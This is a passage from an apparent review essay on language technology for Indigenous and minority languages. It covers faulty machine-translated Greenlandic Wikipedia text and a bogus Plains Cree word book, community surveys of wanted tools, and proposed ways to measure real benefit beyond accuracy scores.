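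The study is small, and Lorentzen knew which translations came from a machine when judging them. Still, the interviews suggest that the software is worse at translating into Greenlandic than from it. Mistakes in Greenlandic can also do more damage, because someone who knows only Danish can spot an odd sentence in Danish but not in Greenlandic. If a developer averages the scores for the two directions, the average can hide how much worse the software does when translating into Greenlandic.

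### The Plains Cree book

*The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives* was sold on Amazon under the name Thomas Bear, supposedly a distinguished expert on the language. It belonged to a series that also included books on Ojibwe and Blackfoot, all with near-identical covers and priced at 45 to 65 Canadian dollars. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* reports that the broadcaster could find no trace of an instructor by that name and that a search for the book's ISBN returned nothing.

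APTN showed the sample text to Kevin Lewis, who teaches Plains Cree. Lewis sensed within seconds that something was wrong. The book translated *nikan*, which means "in the front", as "all", and it contained words Lewis had never seen. Lewis pointed out that Cree doesn't fully have adjectives, since it expresses most things through verbs.

Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, checked sample entries one by one and found that five of eight verbs and three of seven nouns were entirely wrong (Arppe 2024, in *AI*). The entry for "time" was *amisk* ("beaver"), and the entry for "get" was *mîcisow* ("s/he has a meal"). One example sentence, meant to say "I get two medicines", is closer to a garbled "I eat two medicines".

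Nobody has proved that a machine wrote the book. Three AI detectors rated its introduction as 100% machine-written, but such detectors make mistakes. Arppe asked a free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words with example sentences and got text much like the book's. ChatGPT translated *mīhkwā* as "to play" in one answer and "to come" in another. Arppe used a small model from 2024, so the answers are weak evidence of what current models can do in Cree. But they show that the author could have discovered the problem by asking twice, without knowing any Cree.

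Amazon removed the book and several others after APTN contacted the company. A handful of similar titles stayed on sale. An Ojibwe series under the name Noah Whitecloud disappeared after complaints on social media, then came back under new listings. Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* lists Inuktitut and Yurok among the other languages affected. Arppe also found versions for Sanskrit and Kannada, which has tens of millions of speakers in India.

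### From a supported language to training data

People who worry about machine-written text often describe a cycle in which a tool generates text in a language, people who can't read the language publish it, learners copy its mistakes, and developers train the next tool on it. Each step has less evidence behind it than the one before.

| Step | Greenlandic Wikipedia | Plains Cree book |
|---|---|---|
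| A tool produces text in the language | Documented | Documented for ChatGPT, but not as the source of the book |
| Someone who can't read the text publishes it | Very likely, given the nonsense and the lack of Greenlandic contributors | Likely, but the author is unknown |
| Learners take it as a model | Inferred | Inferred |
| Developers train new tools on it | Inferred | Inferred |

Public bodies also publish text they can't read. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026), which Pine wrote with the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, cites unintelligible disaster-relief information that US emergency services sent out in Alaska Native languages after a typhoon. The paper describes the text only as "believed to be AI-translated", but whatever its origin, the emergency services evidently released it without a competent reader's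 approval.

The evidence about learners consists mostly of warnings. One Facebook user bought an Ojibwe verbs book and found it "riddled with inaccurate translations". Anishinabek News quotes a warning that beginners will end up hurt and discouraged when they try to use what they have learned. This is plausible, particularly for someone who lives far from other speakers, but none of these reports describes a learner who picked up a false word. Teachers could check for this by noting whether new students arrive with words from the books.

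Developers have long trained language models on Wikipedia. In a language with few other websites, even a small edition could supply much of the training text, and closing that edition does not delete the copies developers have already downloaded. But developers also filter what they collect. The Jinghpaw team kept only about an eighth of the sentence pairs it found on the web. No one has shown that the Greenlandic articles made a particular translation system worse. A developer could test this by training the same model with and without the articles, then comparing the two versions on text by Greenlandic writers. An ordinary accuracy score would be suitable for this comparison.

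Machine-written text may also affect the language itself, though more slowly. Lorentzen cites a 2023 article by Signe Ravn-Højgaard, who warned that if poor translations spread, the way language models write Greenlandic could influence how people write it.

### Pages published and pages checked

Pine and the two organisations write that false information can do disproportionate harm to languages with few fluent speakers. A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose people publish 600 machine-translated pages a month in each of two languages, using equally accurate tools. One volunteer can check 20 pages a month. Language A has 100 volunteers, and Language B has two. If P is the number of pages published, c the number checked and e the share with a serious error, then

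faulty pages left each month = e × (P − c)

or zero if the volunteers can check everything. The formula assumes that they pick pages at random and fix or delete every faulty one they read.

| | Language A | Language B | B, half the error rate | B, half the error rate, three times the pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages published | 600 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Share with a serious error | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
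| Pages checked | 600 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Faulty pages left | 0 | 168 | 84 | 264 |

The tools for languages A and B have the same accuracy score, but after a year B has 2,016 faulty pages online and A has none. If B's speakers had written 1,000 pages before the machine text arrived, B would now have about twice as many faulty pages as pages written by its speakers. The volunteers have also spent a year checking text when they could have been writing or teaching.

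Machine-written text does less damage to a site when more people are able and willing to check it, and speakers who take no interest in the site provide no protection. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but its Wikipedia had one active administrator to catch the nonsense. The number of speakers probably matters more for books. A beginner in Plains Cree has far fewer sources to check a bad word list against than someone learning Kannada, who can turn to plenty of other books.

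### Fluent editors and careless publishers

Nutserisoq, the translation program that Air Greenland uses, came from the newspaper *Sermitsiaq*, which does have translators to check the output. *Sermitsiaq* has published every article in both Danish and Greenlandic since 1958. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) describes how the Danish start-up Media Catch built Nutserisoq from 23,000 of these articles, going back 20 years. The newspaper's four translators kept their jobs and now correct rough drafts, which the editor, Masaana Egede, expected to save them some time. The newspaper's digital subscriptions more than doubled after it began offering the tool to subscribers.

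This account comes from an editor with a product to sell, and it includes no timings like those for Seneca or Ikema. Still, it is good evidence that the same kind of software can help one publisher and harm another. At *Sermitsiaq*, P never exceeds c because a translator reads every article before it appears. If a developer later trains on those articles, the text will be partly machine-written but corrected, which is much less worrying than the text of the Cree book.

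The dictionary of nonsense sold on Amazon also supports the view that people are mainly to blame, since somebody chose to sell it and Amazon agreed to carry it. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, but a dishonest seller can ignore the rule. David Gerhard, head of computer science at the University of Manitoba, told APTN News that he saw no way to police such books and that the best remedy was to teach the public to be careful. A buyer can check for a real author and a registered ISBN without knowing any Cree. But a developer who offers a language to everyone can foresee that some users won't be able to read it, so careless publishing partly results from how companies release their tools.

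Higher accuracy would clearly help. In the calculation, halving the error rate halves the number of faulty pages, and a tool that never made serious errors would leave none. But the gain disappears if people use the better tool three times as much. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Lewis distrusted the Cree book within seconds because nearly everything in it was wrong, but a tired volunteer could miss one false word on an otherwise good page.

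### What a score would have to include

A test for this kind of harm would first need to treat a false answer as worse than no answer. Suppose a benchmark gave the Cree book one point for every entry that was not entirely wrong. By Arppe's count it would get 7 out of 15, or 47%, while a blank page would get nothing. A learner would be better off with the blank page. This is the assumption of equivalent failures again, and a penalty k for each wrong entry would correct it:

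score = (right − k × wrong) / entries

The book then scores (7 − 8k) / 15, which is below the blank page's zero when k is more than 0.875. The blank page therefore scores higher even at k = 1, where a false word does as much harm as a true one does good. Speakers and teachers are best placed to set k, and they might set it far higher for a beginners' dictionary than for drafts sent to a newspaper's translators.

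The developer would also have to report separate scores for writing and reading the language, and count how many of the serious errors come with a warning that a user who can't read the language would understand.

Even then, the score would be the same for Languages A and B. To tell them apart, a developer needs P and c, which no set of test sentences contains. A company that runs a translation service can count how much text its users request in a language, though not how much of it they publish. A language body or the administrators of a website could estimate how much text they can check. If users request far more than can be checked, the company could offer translation out of the language and hold back translation into it until speakers agree that the tool is good enough.

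## What speakers, teachers and language bodies ask for

Researchers have asked language teachers in North America, people who work with Aboriginal communities in Australia, and several hundred speakers of regional languages in Indonesia what language technology they want. The answers depend a good deal on what people use their language for. Teachers of endangered languages mostly want help with teaching, while many speakers of larger regional languages want the search engines and translators that English speakers already have.

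### Help with teaching

Liu and colleagues informally surveyed 23 language teachers from the Karuk community of northern California and the Cayuga, Mohawk and Seneca communities of the north-east. Five were Master Speakers, fluent speakers who pass the language on to apprentices by ear. Most of the others had learned their community's language as a second language. The teachers answered yes or no to whether each of several technologies could be useful. One said no to learning apps, three to software that splits words into their meaningful parts, four to speech recognition and four to automatic video processing.

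These numbers can't be used to rank the tools, because the most popular had only three more supporters than the least popular, and nobody had to say what they would give up to get one. The comments are more informative. One teacher lived far from any class and learned largely from a dictionary that showed the parts of each word, which let the teacher work out new words without looking them up. Another wanted video "to watch the elders' mouths when they speak" and to see their facial expressions. A third thought apps could let learners practice without embarrassment. The angriest comment was about speech recognition, from a teacher who saw it as a way for linguists to fund themselves. The teacher wrote that it "doesn't create new speakers" and only produces texts for an archive's shelves.

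Researchers can score a speech recogniser or a word splitter against reference answers, but a learning app has no such answers, and the results the teachers want from it, such as more confident learners, take months to appear. Liu and colleagues find that most research on endangered languages focuses on developing technology and seldom discusses how it would fit into a community's teaching. They name exceptions, including *Kawennón:nis*, which conjugates Mohawk verbs, and an online dictionary that the Hupa community in California uses. Liu and colleagues did not ask the teachers about machine translation, one of the field's most heavily benchmarked tasks, so their survey can't show whether these teachers want it.

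Their own project for Cayuga, which has about 50 first-language speakers, began with a question to the community. Members said that it helped students when teachers split long verbs into parts and coloured each part differently. A linguist now splits about 50 words a week by hand, and a colleague trains a model on the results. After 262 words, the model's F1 score was about 50%, and the pair plan to report back when it reaches 75%. The task came from the community's need, but the researchers chose the 75% target, and only a teacher could say whether a worksheet with that many mistakes would be worth correcting.

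Some requests involve no software. A Karuk elder wanted all the speakers to meet and talk at least once a month, so that anyone missing a word could ask the others. Another elder described sitting alone and thinking about friends who had died. Liu and colleagues conclude that sessions with elders must allow time for this grief before language work can start. Planning based only on the hours of audio needed will therefore underestimate the demands on the people who provide the recordings.

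### Whether technology takes money from classes

The First Peoples' Cultural Council, which the government of British Columbia set up in 1990 to support First Nations' languages and arts, shares the angry teacher's concern about money. In its June 2026 paper with Pine and the Endangered Languages Project, the council argues that companies exaggerate what AI can do for Indigenous languages, which diverts money and interest from the "steady, community-led work" that keeps people speaking a language. Companies may demonstrate a tool in English, for example, without explaining that almost no AI technology can yet match that quality in any Indigenous language.

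The paper gives no figures for the money lost. Its argument is strongest where a language programme must choose between a software contract and a teacher because both come out of one budget. It is weaker where a technology company pays from research funds that no school would have received. Even then, a project can take up elders' limited time for teaching. If a community has four elders who can each give five hours a week, and a recording project takes eight of those 20 hours, 12 remain for teaching, whoever pays for the project. A funder could check for this effect by asking communities how many hours of classes they held before, during and after a technology project.

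More accurate tools would address the charge of exaggeration, but they would change this calculation only if they also saved the elders time. They would not address the paper's complaints about consent. Pine and the two organisations write that Meta used recordings from a religious publisher to build synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada, then released them without the speakers' knowledge or permission. Communities also fear that someone will imitate the voices of members who have died, and more accurate synthetic voices make this worse. The paper also lists environmental harm, including hydroelectric dams that take Indigenous land in Quebec, where much of Canada's AI computing takes place.

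The Council advises communities not to rush into partnerships, to decide what they want a tool for, and to consider restricting access to some of their language data. A companion list gives ten questions to put to technology companies. Several concern consent and ownership, but others cover whether qualified speakers assess a model before its release and how the company prevents the release of models that work badly. The Council therefore wants speakers' assessments of accuracy to be able to stop a release.

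### Opening archives and keeping the results

Cooper and colleagues heard similar priorities in Australia, though mostly from researchers rather than speakers. In hour-long interviews between October 2022 and June 2023, all 17 participants insisted that a project start from a community's need, which an outsider may take years to recognise. Many argued against arriving with a solution, and some suggested showing people existing tools and letting them experiment.

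Most said that the communities they worked with wanted language technology mainly to pass on culture. Several recommended making archives easier to use, with tools for labelling and searching recordings, as the Muruwari project did. Others asked for work on signed Aboriginal languages, which text and speech benchmarks leave out.

Interviewees also worried about what happens when the funding stops. "Apps and websites are disposable", one said, and advised storing the data in an archival format instead. Liu and colleagues add that Master Speakers should receive copies of all their data and at least a share of the copyright, which their descendants would inherit. In their imagined example, the Coyote community lost its recordings because a professor stopped returning them. Two dictionary apps could be equally accurate at release, but if one stores its recordings in a format that no other software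 can open, the community may have to start again five years later.

Researchers who want their work to reach many languages may find all this slow. As a compromise, several interviewees proposed designing a tool with one community and then turning it into a "digital shell", a template that other communities could fill with their own words and recordings. This spreads the cost of programming, but it only helps other communities if they want the kind of tool the first one chose.

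Twelve of the 17 interviewees were not Indigenous, five were Aboriginal, and none came from the Torres Strait Islands. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their insight into what communities think. They also began with researchers they knew and asked them to suggest others, which may partly explain why all the interviewees agreed about long relationships. For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) consulted community leaders, teachers and language activists instead. They too concluded that projects need native speakers and community members, though in differing degrees.

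### Standardised, local and contact languages

Cooper's interviewees also recommended support for Aboriginal English, Australian Kriol and Torres Strait Creole, which many communities use to deal with schools, clinics and employers. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) offers a way to reconcile this with the wish to pass on ancestral languages. Bird, a linguist who works in a Kunwinjku-speaking community in Arnhem Land, distinguishes languages by what people do with them, and objects to ranking them on a single scale by how much data they have.

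| Kind of language | Main uses | Tools that make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised, or becoming so (English, Irish, Zulu) | Writing, school, government and mass media | Translation, speech recognition and the other usual tools |
| Local (Kunwinjku) | Family, stories and knowledge of the land, mostly in speech | Help with learning, and with finding and discussing words in recordings |
| Contact (Kriol, Aboriginal English) | Trade, work, services and talk with other groups | Speech recognition and other tools that cope with regional speech |

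One language can belong in more than one row, and many people speak one of each kind. Bird gives the example of an emergency warning in French. A machine can translate it into English, which is the only step that needs software. Someone who knows both English and Aboriginal English then explains it to neighbours, who pass it on in their own languages. People will often reply in the contact language, so a speech recogniser for their English may help them more than one for their local language.

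A translation with a perfect BLEU score can also contain bad advice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian authorities told Yolŋu people in Arnhem Land to wash their hands and stand apart from each other. Many of their houses are overcrowded, so the second instruction made little sense, and Bird suggests that "stay in your family groups" would have suited them better. Yolŋu elders also objected that the authorities had bypassed them and chosen one person to deliver the news. The elders wanted to discuss the virus with health workers and decide together what to tell people.

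For local languages, Bird proposes "sparse transcription", in which speakers and learners pick out words that interest them from a recording, discuss their meaning, and add them to a dictionary, rather than writing down everything. The dictionary entries help software find the same words elsewhere. Bird had noticed that people in Arnhem Land wrote only enough to retell a story. If they note 20 words of a 200-word story, the missing words alone put the word error rate at 90%, even though the notes are all they need to retell it.

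Bird quotes Roland Kuhn, of Canada's National Research Council, as saying that of the Indigenous communities his team had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in machine translation between their own language and English or French. The others were more interested in tools for learning and using their languages. The Inuit exception fits Bird's scheme because Inuktitut is an official language of the territory of Nunavut, whose government needs to publish in it. Kuhn's remark summarizes conversations and includes no count of participants.

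The scheme's weak point is its reliance on bilingual neighbours. Someone who speaks only a local language may not want a relative to interpret at the doctor's, or may have no relative who can. This is a reason to ask speakers before concluding that they can do without translation software.

### Speakers who want search and translation

Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, asked people across Indonesia to rate the importance of six tools for their regional languages. They received 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 languages. For most tools, a "very important" earned three points, an "important" two and a "not very important" one. With N₃, N₂ and N₁ as the numbers of those answers and N as the number of people,

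importance = (3N₃ + 2N₂ + N₁) / 3N

A tool scores 1 if everyone considers it very important and 0 if everyone considers it unimportant. The table shows these scores for all respondents and for two groups. Threatened languages are at risk, and moribund languages are close to disappearing.

| Tool | All (811 people) | Threatened languages (196) | Moribund languages (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
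| Translation | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Grammar checking | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Text to speech | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Speech to text | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Digital assistants | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Speakers of threatened languages rated every tool higher than the average respondent did. This counts against the view that only speakers of large, secure languages want mainstream technology. It doesn't refute Bird, because Al Kautsar and colleagues did not record which languages people write or use only at home. But a researcher who refused to build a translator because the language was small would be going against the wishes of many of these respondents. They most often asked for translation from a regional language into Indonesian. Mistakes also do less harm in that direction, as with Greenlandic and Danish.

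The survey probably overstates enthusiasm. The team distributed an online form through its professional contacts, including language teachers and local language ambassadors, and offered a prize draw. Nearly all the respondents used a phone or computer daily, and 83% had an undergraduate or graduate education. Respondents could also call a tool important without giving anything up. The translation score isn't quite comparable with the others because the team calculated it from the number of uses each person ticked. Someone who badly needed translation for one purpose therefore counted as finding it "important" rather than "very important".

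The survey includes 17 speakers of moribund languages, so one person can change a score by almost 0.06. The drop for most tools is still large, which leads Al Kautsar and colleagues to argue that developers should act before a language becomes moribund. An official told them about Beilel, which only five pairs of siblings still partly understand. The community mostly speaks Kabola, a neighbouring language, and had turned down the government's offers to revitalise Beilel. The survey compares different people at one moment, so it can't show that earlier technology would have kept speakers interested. The siblings may also have considered the offers and decided against them.

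Creole speakers also disagree about which tools they want. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022) draws on experts and a survey of creole speakers, who wanted speech technology most. Many also wanted translation and question answering, but no tool was equally welcome everywhere. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), which summarises the survey, reports that it had 37 respondents and that those highly proficient in the local prestige language were less interested in creole tools. Spellcheckers were controversial. In some places, a speech recogniser for the dominant language that also handles the creole may serve people better than a separate creole recogniser.

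*Kreyòl-MT* (2024), a translation project for creoles of the Americas and Africa, accepts that speakers disagree about whether translation software is desirable. Its developers expect it to help mainly people who speak only a creole. Many of them have limited literacy, so they might gain more from translated speech than from the text the project produces. A written online survey is likely to miss them, so the people who would gain most from translation may be the least likely to tell researchers they want it.

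### Speech recognition for Aboriginal English

About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Australian Aboriginal English. It grew out of forced contact with British settlers and has its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, such as *dardy* ("good"), from the Nyungar language. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Google and the University of Western Australia to improve speech recognition for this variety of English.

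The most practical benefit of better speech recognition would be on the automated phone lines that banks and government offices increasingly use, where callers may give up if the software gets their words wrong. It would also help people who dictate messages because they are driving, have dyslexia or can't see well, and it would improve video captions.

The team lists risks alongside these benefits. When software misunderstands speakers of a stigmatised variety, they may blame themselves or feel that it wasn't made for them. Some might prefer to switch to standard English with a machine if that got the job done faster. The software could also change how people present themselves in writing. Many Indigenous Australians choose the spelling *Blak* over *Black*. A voice search can change *Blak* to *Black* without harm, but in a message to a cousin, the change replaces the writer's own choice.

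Participation changed several parts of the design. In earlier research, Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard, a Nyungar researcher, recorded people "yarning", an Indigenous form of storytelling and conversation. Those recordings contain stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide, and remain closed. For recordings that Google would use, the two recommended prompts and storyboards on general subjects, and an Indigenous-owned company designed them. People can record at home instead of visiting a university or an office. Indigenous research assistants will check the recordings and delete sensitive material before anyone shares them. This approach is safer for the speakers, but it may produce less natural speech than yarning, and a recogniser trained on that speech could do worse with everyday conversation.

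It also changed the scoring. *Gadigal* and *Cadigal* are two accepted spellings for the same people and their land in Sydney, while *Kukatja* and *Kukatj* are unrelated languages whose homelands lie thousands of kilometres apart. Each pair differs by one letter in seven, so both get a character error rate of 14% and a word error rate of 100%, although only the second difference is a mistake. The team will therefore add a list of accepted spellings to its word error rate calculation and interview community members about how much an exact transcript matters to them.

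The community had less say over whether to build a recogniser. The team acknowledges that Google set the technological goal, which prevented Indigenous people from having full control. As evidence that speakers would benefit, the team cites the interviews by Cooper and colleagues, in which mostly non-Indigenous researchers recommended supporting contact languages. It also admits that little research exists on what speakers of Aboriginal English need. The research agreement's clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property only commits the parties to agree on how far the relevant protocols should apply.

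Hutchinson and colleagues report a design rather than results, so it is too early to say whether callers will get through to their bank more often. Even when results arrive, there will be no comparable project built without participation to measure them against. The changes to the prompts and the spelling list are still useful, since speakers who object to a prompt won't record, and developers will be under pressure to remove *Blak* if a scorer counts it as an error.

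### Who may speak for a language

In one of its ten questions, the Council asks how a company knows that the speakers it consults have "the mandate and authority" to share or verify their community's information. Being fluent or working on the project doesn't give a speaker that authority. Hutchinson and colleagues say that their Indigenous co-investigators, designers and transcribers cannot represent all the peoples who speak Aboriginal English. The Yolŋu elders had the same complaint about the person the authorities picked to spread the news.

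Cooper and colleagues recommend working through a community's representative bodies, which have more bargaining power than individuals and already have relationships that outsiders lack. But a body's priorities may differ from those of individual speakers. The Māori radio station's decision to rank elders' speech first might not suit a commuter who wants to dictate a text message, and speakers from another region might rank their own dialect first. In the Indonesian survey, speakers of three Javanese dialects differed over which tools they wanted.

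How much agreement a project needs depends on how it affects the people who object. A learner who prefers to transcribe by hand, as most of the Seneca learners did, can leave a recogniser off while others use it. The four teachers who saw no use for speech recognition lose little if it takes none of the programme's money or its elders' time. But a majority in a survey isn't enough to justify releasing a recording of a dead relative or publishing a website full of false words in a community's language, because the people who object can't opt out of either.

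Giving every objector a veto wouldn't work. In Indonesia, 11% of respondents opposed using public text or audio to build tools for regional languages. If the four million speakers of Bugis held the same views, 440,000 would object, and requiring unanimity would deny the tools to everyone else. Developers could instead leave out the objectors' recordings and still have plenty to work with. But in a language with four elders, leaving out one removes a quarter of the voices, and a family that withholds its tapes may be withholding the only recording of a particular story. The family may be right to do so, but a learner who hoped to hear that story also has a claim, and an outside researcher has no standing to decide between them.

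## Measures of benefit proposed alongside or in place of accuracy

Once a community has decided what it wants from a tool, evaluators can check whether people are getting it. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, from counting the taps needed to write a message to recording who controls the data, but few projects have tried any of them.

### How rarely researchers measure benefit

*More on evaluating impact* (Reiter, 2025) defines real-world impact as a measurable change in a result that matters, caused by a system in everyday use. Two reviews support Reiter's estimate that about one paper in a thousand measures this. A review of language software for cancer care found no paper that came close, and another review found only four among 125 evaluation papers, which apparently were not selected systematically. Some companies told Reiter that they measure impact but keep the results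 confidential. They are also reluctant to publish bad news about their products, so the published results probably look better than the full set would.

Papers on smaller languages often promise social benefits. Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, examined 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource technology. Serving a particular community was a stated goal in 55% of them, and reducing inequality in 48%. They judged that 42% relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, warnings of language loss or self-citation. They also compared ten of the papers with ten on English or Chinese that tackled the same tasks. The papers on smaller languages more often promised results such as disaster relief or calmer ethnic relations, even when their main contribution was a benchmark.

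The sample probably exaggerates the problem because the team searched for terms such as "revival" and "decolonization" and read mainly introductions, where researchers tend to make their largest promises. Ousidhoum and colleagues add that reviewers may expect such promises from people who work on languages other than English.

Users' own reports of whether a tool helps them can also be wrong. Reiter describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, half of them with AI assistance. They thought the assistance was useful, but it made them 19% slower. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the figure is out of date, but people can still misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

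### Time and keystrokes saved

The Seneca and Ikema trials timed a few volunteers to measure the share of time saved. *GlossAssist* (Shandilya, Buchholz and Palmer, 2026) presents a tool that helps linguists with glossing, which means splitting each word into its parts and labelling what each part does. The tool suggests labels and automatically logs the time spent on each sentence, along with every suggestion the linguist accepts, changes or rejects. The team built it because few field linguists had adopted earlier glossing software, despite that software's good benchmark scores. The team has not yet run its planned user studies.

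Timing can overstate a tool's benefit, because a linguist who accepts every suggestion without reading it will be very fast. Shandilya and colleagues recognise this risk and are adding warnings for doubtful suggestions. A second linguist would also need to check a sample of the accepted labels.

Developers sometimes release a tool before anyone has measured whether it saves time. *A Summary of the First Workshop on Language Technology for Language Documentation* (Neubig, Rijhwani and colleagues, 2020) describes Allosaurus, a recogniser that transcribes speech in any language into phonetic symbols. It had learned whispered vowels from Japanese and transcribed them in languages that have none, which made its drafts tedious to correct. Restricting it to the sounds of the language being transcribed improved recognition by 11% to 13% and, in the team's view, made correction much more practical.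 An app based on Allosaurus was already online, but nobody had measured whether it helped people document a language.

For keyboards, the usual measure is the keystroke saving rate (KSR). *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023), on typing aids for people with severe motor impairments, defines it as

KSR = 1 − Nₐ / N_c

where N_c is the number of characters in the finished text and Nₐ is the number of keystrokes and other actions, such as choosing a suggestion. Someone who types four letters of a twelve-letter word and then taps the right suggestion performs five actions and saves 58%. A developer can simulate this without recruiting anybody, but a clear win may be hard for a typist to notice. In *Syllable-level Neural Language Model for Agglutinative Language* (2017), the new system saved 37.6% and its best rival 33.2%, so a 100-character message took about 62 taps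 instead of 67.

The rate also doesn't measure a more basic need, which is to type the language without difficulty. *Open-Source FUTO Keyboard Layouts and Predictive Text for a Few Endangered Languages* (Hämäläinen, Rueter and Alnajjar, 2026) cites a study in which Irish speakers struggled to type accented letters and complained that their phones kept applying English corrections. Suppose a 30-character message in Irish takes 36 actions because the writer has to undo some of those corrections. A keyboard that did not correct Irish words would cut this to 30 actions but have a KSR of zero.

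Hämäläinen and colleagues made predictive keyboards for five endangered languages related to Finnish. For Livonian, one of the five, they had only about 3,000 words of text, too few to show which words are common. They therefore assumed that the translation of a common Finnish word is probably common in Livonian too, and used the Livonian text mainly to estimate which grammatical endings are frequent. They report neither a keystroke savings rate (KSR) nor a trial with users. The most informative trial would compare how many messages people write in their own language before and after they install the keyboard.

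### Finding recordings and rating results

An archive can measure the share of requests for which someone finds a useful recording within a set time. The searchers need to be real people. *Enabling Interactive Transcription in an Indigenous Community* (2020) used a simulated user to test software that finds known words in recordings of Kunwinjku and Mboshi, and concluded that the approach might be viable. But a simulated user always understands the task, unlike most of the Kunwok speakers who later tried a word-spotting app. The main weakness of counting successful searches is that, unless someone has listened to every tape, nobody knows whether a search failed because the software missed the recording or because the archive never had it.

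Teachers and elders can rate qualities that no program can score. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, suggest having community evaluators rate whether a system has kept the speaker's meaning and social stance. Hindi, for example, has a respectful word for "you" (*aap*) and a familiar one (*tum*), and software that treats them as the same can turn a polite request into a rude one. Ratings work well for this because the listener's reaction matters most. They work less well for measuring time saved, as the programmers showed, and raters may give higher scores when they know the researchers.

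### Learning and lasting use

A learning gain is how much more pupils' test scores improve with a tool than those of similar pupils without it. If one class rises from 40 to 55 points with an app and another rises from 42 to 52 without it, the gain is 15 − 10 = 5 points. *LLMersion* (2026), on language practice at home, cites a pooled analysis that found teaching with technology at least as effective as teaching without it, and more effective in the most rigorous studies.

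*LLMersion* also cites evidence that accuracy can mislead learners. Dictation systems transcribed native speakers with 90% accuracy and native speakers of Chinese with 72%, but the systems' accuracy did not correlate with how intelligible people judged the speakers to be. A learner therefore can't tell from the transcript whether a person would have understood them.

Measuring a learning gain takes months, a comparison class and a reliable test. Many small languages have no such test, but Hawaiian immersion schools, which teach entirely in Hawaiian, do have assessments in the language. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes an effort to develop these assessments with AI while the community keeps authority over the language and ownership of the data. With the schools' consent, a developer could use such assessments to test whether a tool helps pupils.

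Lasting use is the number of people who still do something worthwhile with a tool after its developers have left, perhaps a year later. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, recommends following users over time because early enthusiasm may fade. But frequent use doesn't prove benefit, and people may stop using a tool built for one job, such as transcribing a box of tapes, because it has done that job.

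### Coverage and control

Evaluators measure coverage by reporting results for each dialect and age group and judging the tool partly by the worst result. The Irish recogniser's results for Ulster showed why an average isn't enough. In a small language, though, the groups soon become tiny. *Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025) reports 790 Maliseet speakers, and most fluent speakers of the three languages are seniors. A score for young Maliseet speakers from one village might come from a single person whom everyone could identify.

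Control means the power to decide who may collect, correct, reuse or withdraw recordings, and whether to release a tool at all. An evaluator can read the agreements, but Chang considers checking whether accepted corrections change the system more informative than counting consultation meetings. A community could also ask the developer to remove one recording and see how long it takes. Control matters in its own right, but it doesn't ensure that a tool works or that anyone finds it useful.

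### Engagement as a criterion in peer review

Research papers rarely give reviewers the information to judge any of this. Liu and colleagues conclude that too few accounts exist of how researchers worked with a community. Cooper and colleagues would make the process of engagement a core criterion for papers on Indigenous languages. Their recommendations suggest that a reviewer could check, for example, how the researchers learned of a need, whether they worked through a representative body, who owns the data, and where it will be stored when the project ends.

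Suppose one paper reports a word error rate of 18% on recordings taken from the web, and another reports 20% on recordings that a language council agreed to share for a dictionary. A reviewer who looks only at accuracy would prefer the first. Under a new criterion that also considers consent, the first team would have to explain why it used the recordings without asking anyone's permission.

A reviewer in another country can't easily verify such an account, and authors may learn to write convincing ones. The patchy answers on the EMNLP 2025 responsible-research forms give reason for caution. The criterion would also add work for researchers who study their own small language and may already face harsher reviews than those who work on English. Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether they would accept the same claim about a high-resource language, and if not, what justifies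 the difference. This would discourage exaggerated promises without demanding more evidence from some authors than from others.

### Three frameworks from 2026

Three recent proposals combine several measures. All of them keep accuracy scores.

In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (October 2026), Nayeem and Rafiei audited 16 widely used benchmarks, 11 of text and five that paired images with text. They distinguished source users, who supplied a benchmark's content and judgements, from target users, whose needs its score is supposed to represent. All 16 benchmarks documented their source users in a form that others could inspect. All mentioned an intended use or audience, but none did so in enough detail for anyone to check whether the score applied to those people.

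They also rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, using other valid spellings, dates or times, such as "19:00" for "7 pm". The share marked exactly right fell from 100% to 33.3%. They tested few answers, so the true drop could be anywhere from 36 to 92 points.

Their checklist has six items for benchmark makers to report: who produced the content, whom the score is meant to represent, who judged the answers, which spelling and other conventions apply, how the scoring treats valid alternatives, and what information lets others trace the sources. The Māori radio station had identified its target users when it ranked elders' speech first. None of the 16 collections tests an Indigenous language, and even a perfectly documented benchmark may not predict benefit to speakers.

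Cunningham and colleagues, writing in August, audit speech recognition as people use it. They look for misrecognition (wrong words), misalignment (right words but the wrong meaning or tone) and mistrust (people giving up on the system or refusing to use it). Their minimum audit has five steps:

1. Define the setting, the language varieties, the users and the risks.
2. Build a test set with ordinary requests, mixed languages, idioms, polite forms and things the system should refuse.
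3. Appoint fluent evaluators for each variety, a technical evaluator and, where mistakes could be serious, a local expert.
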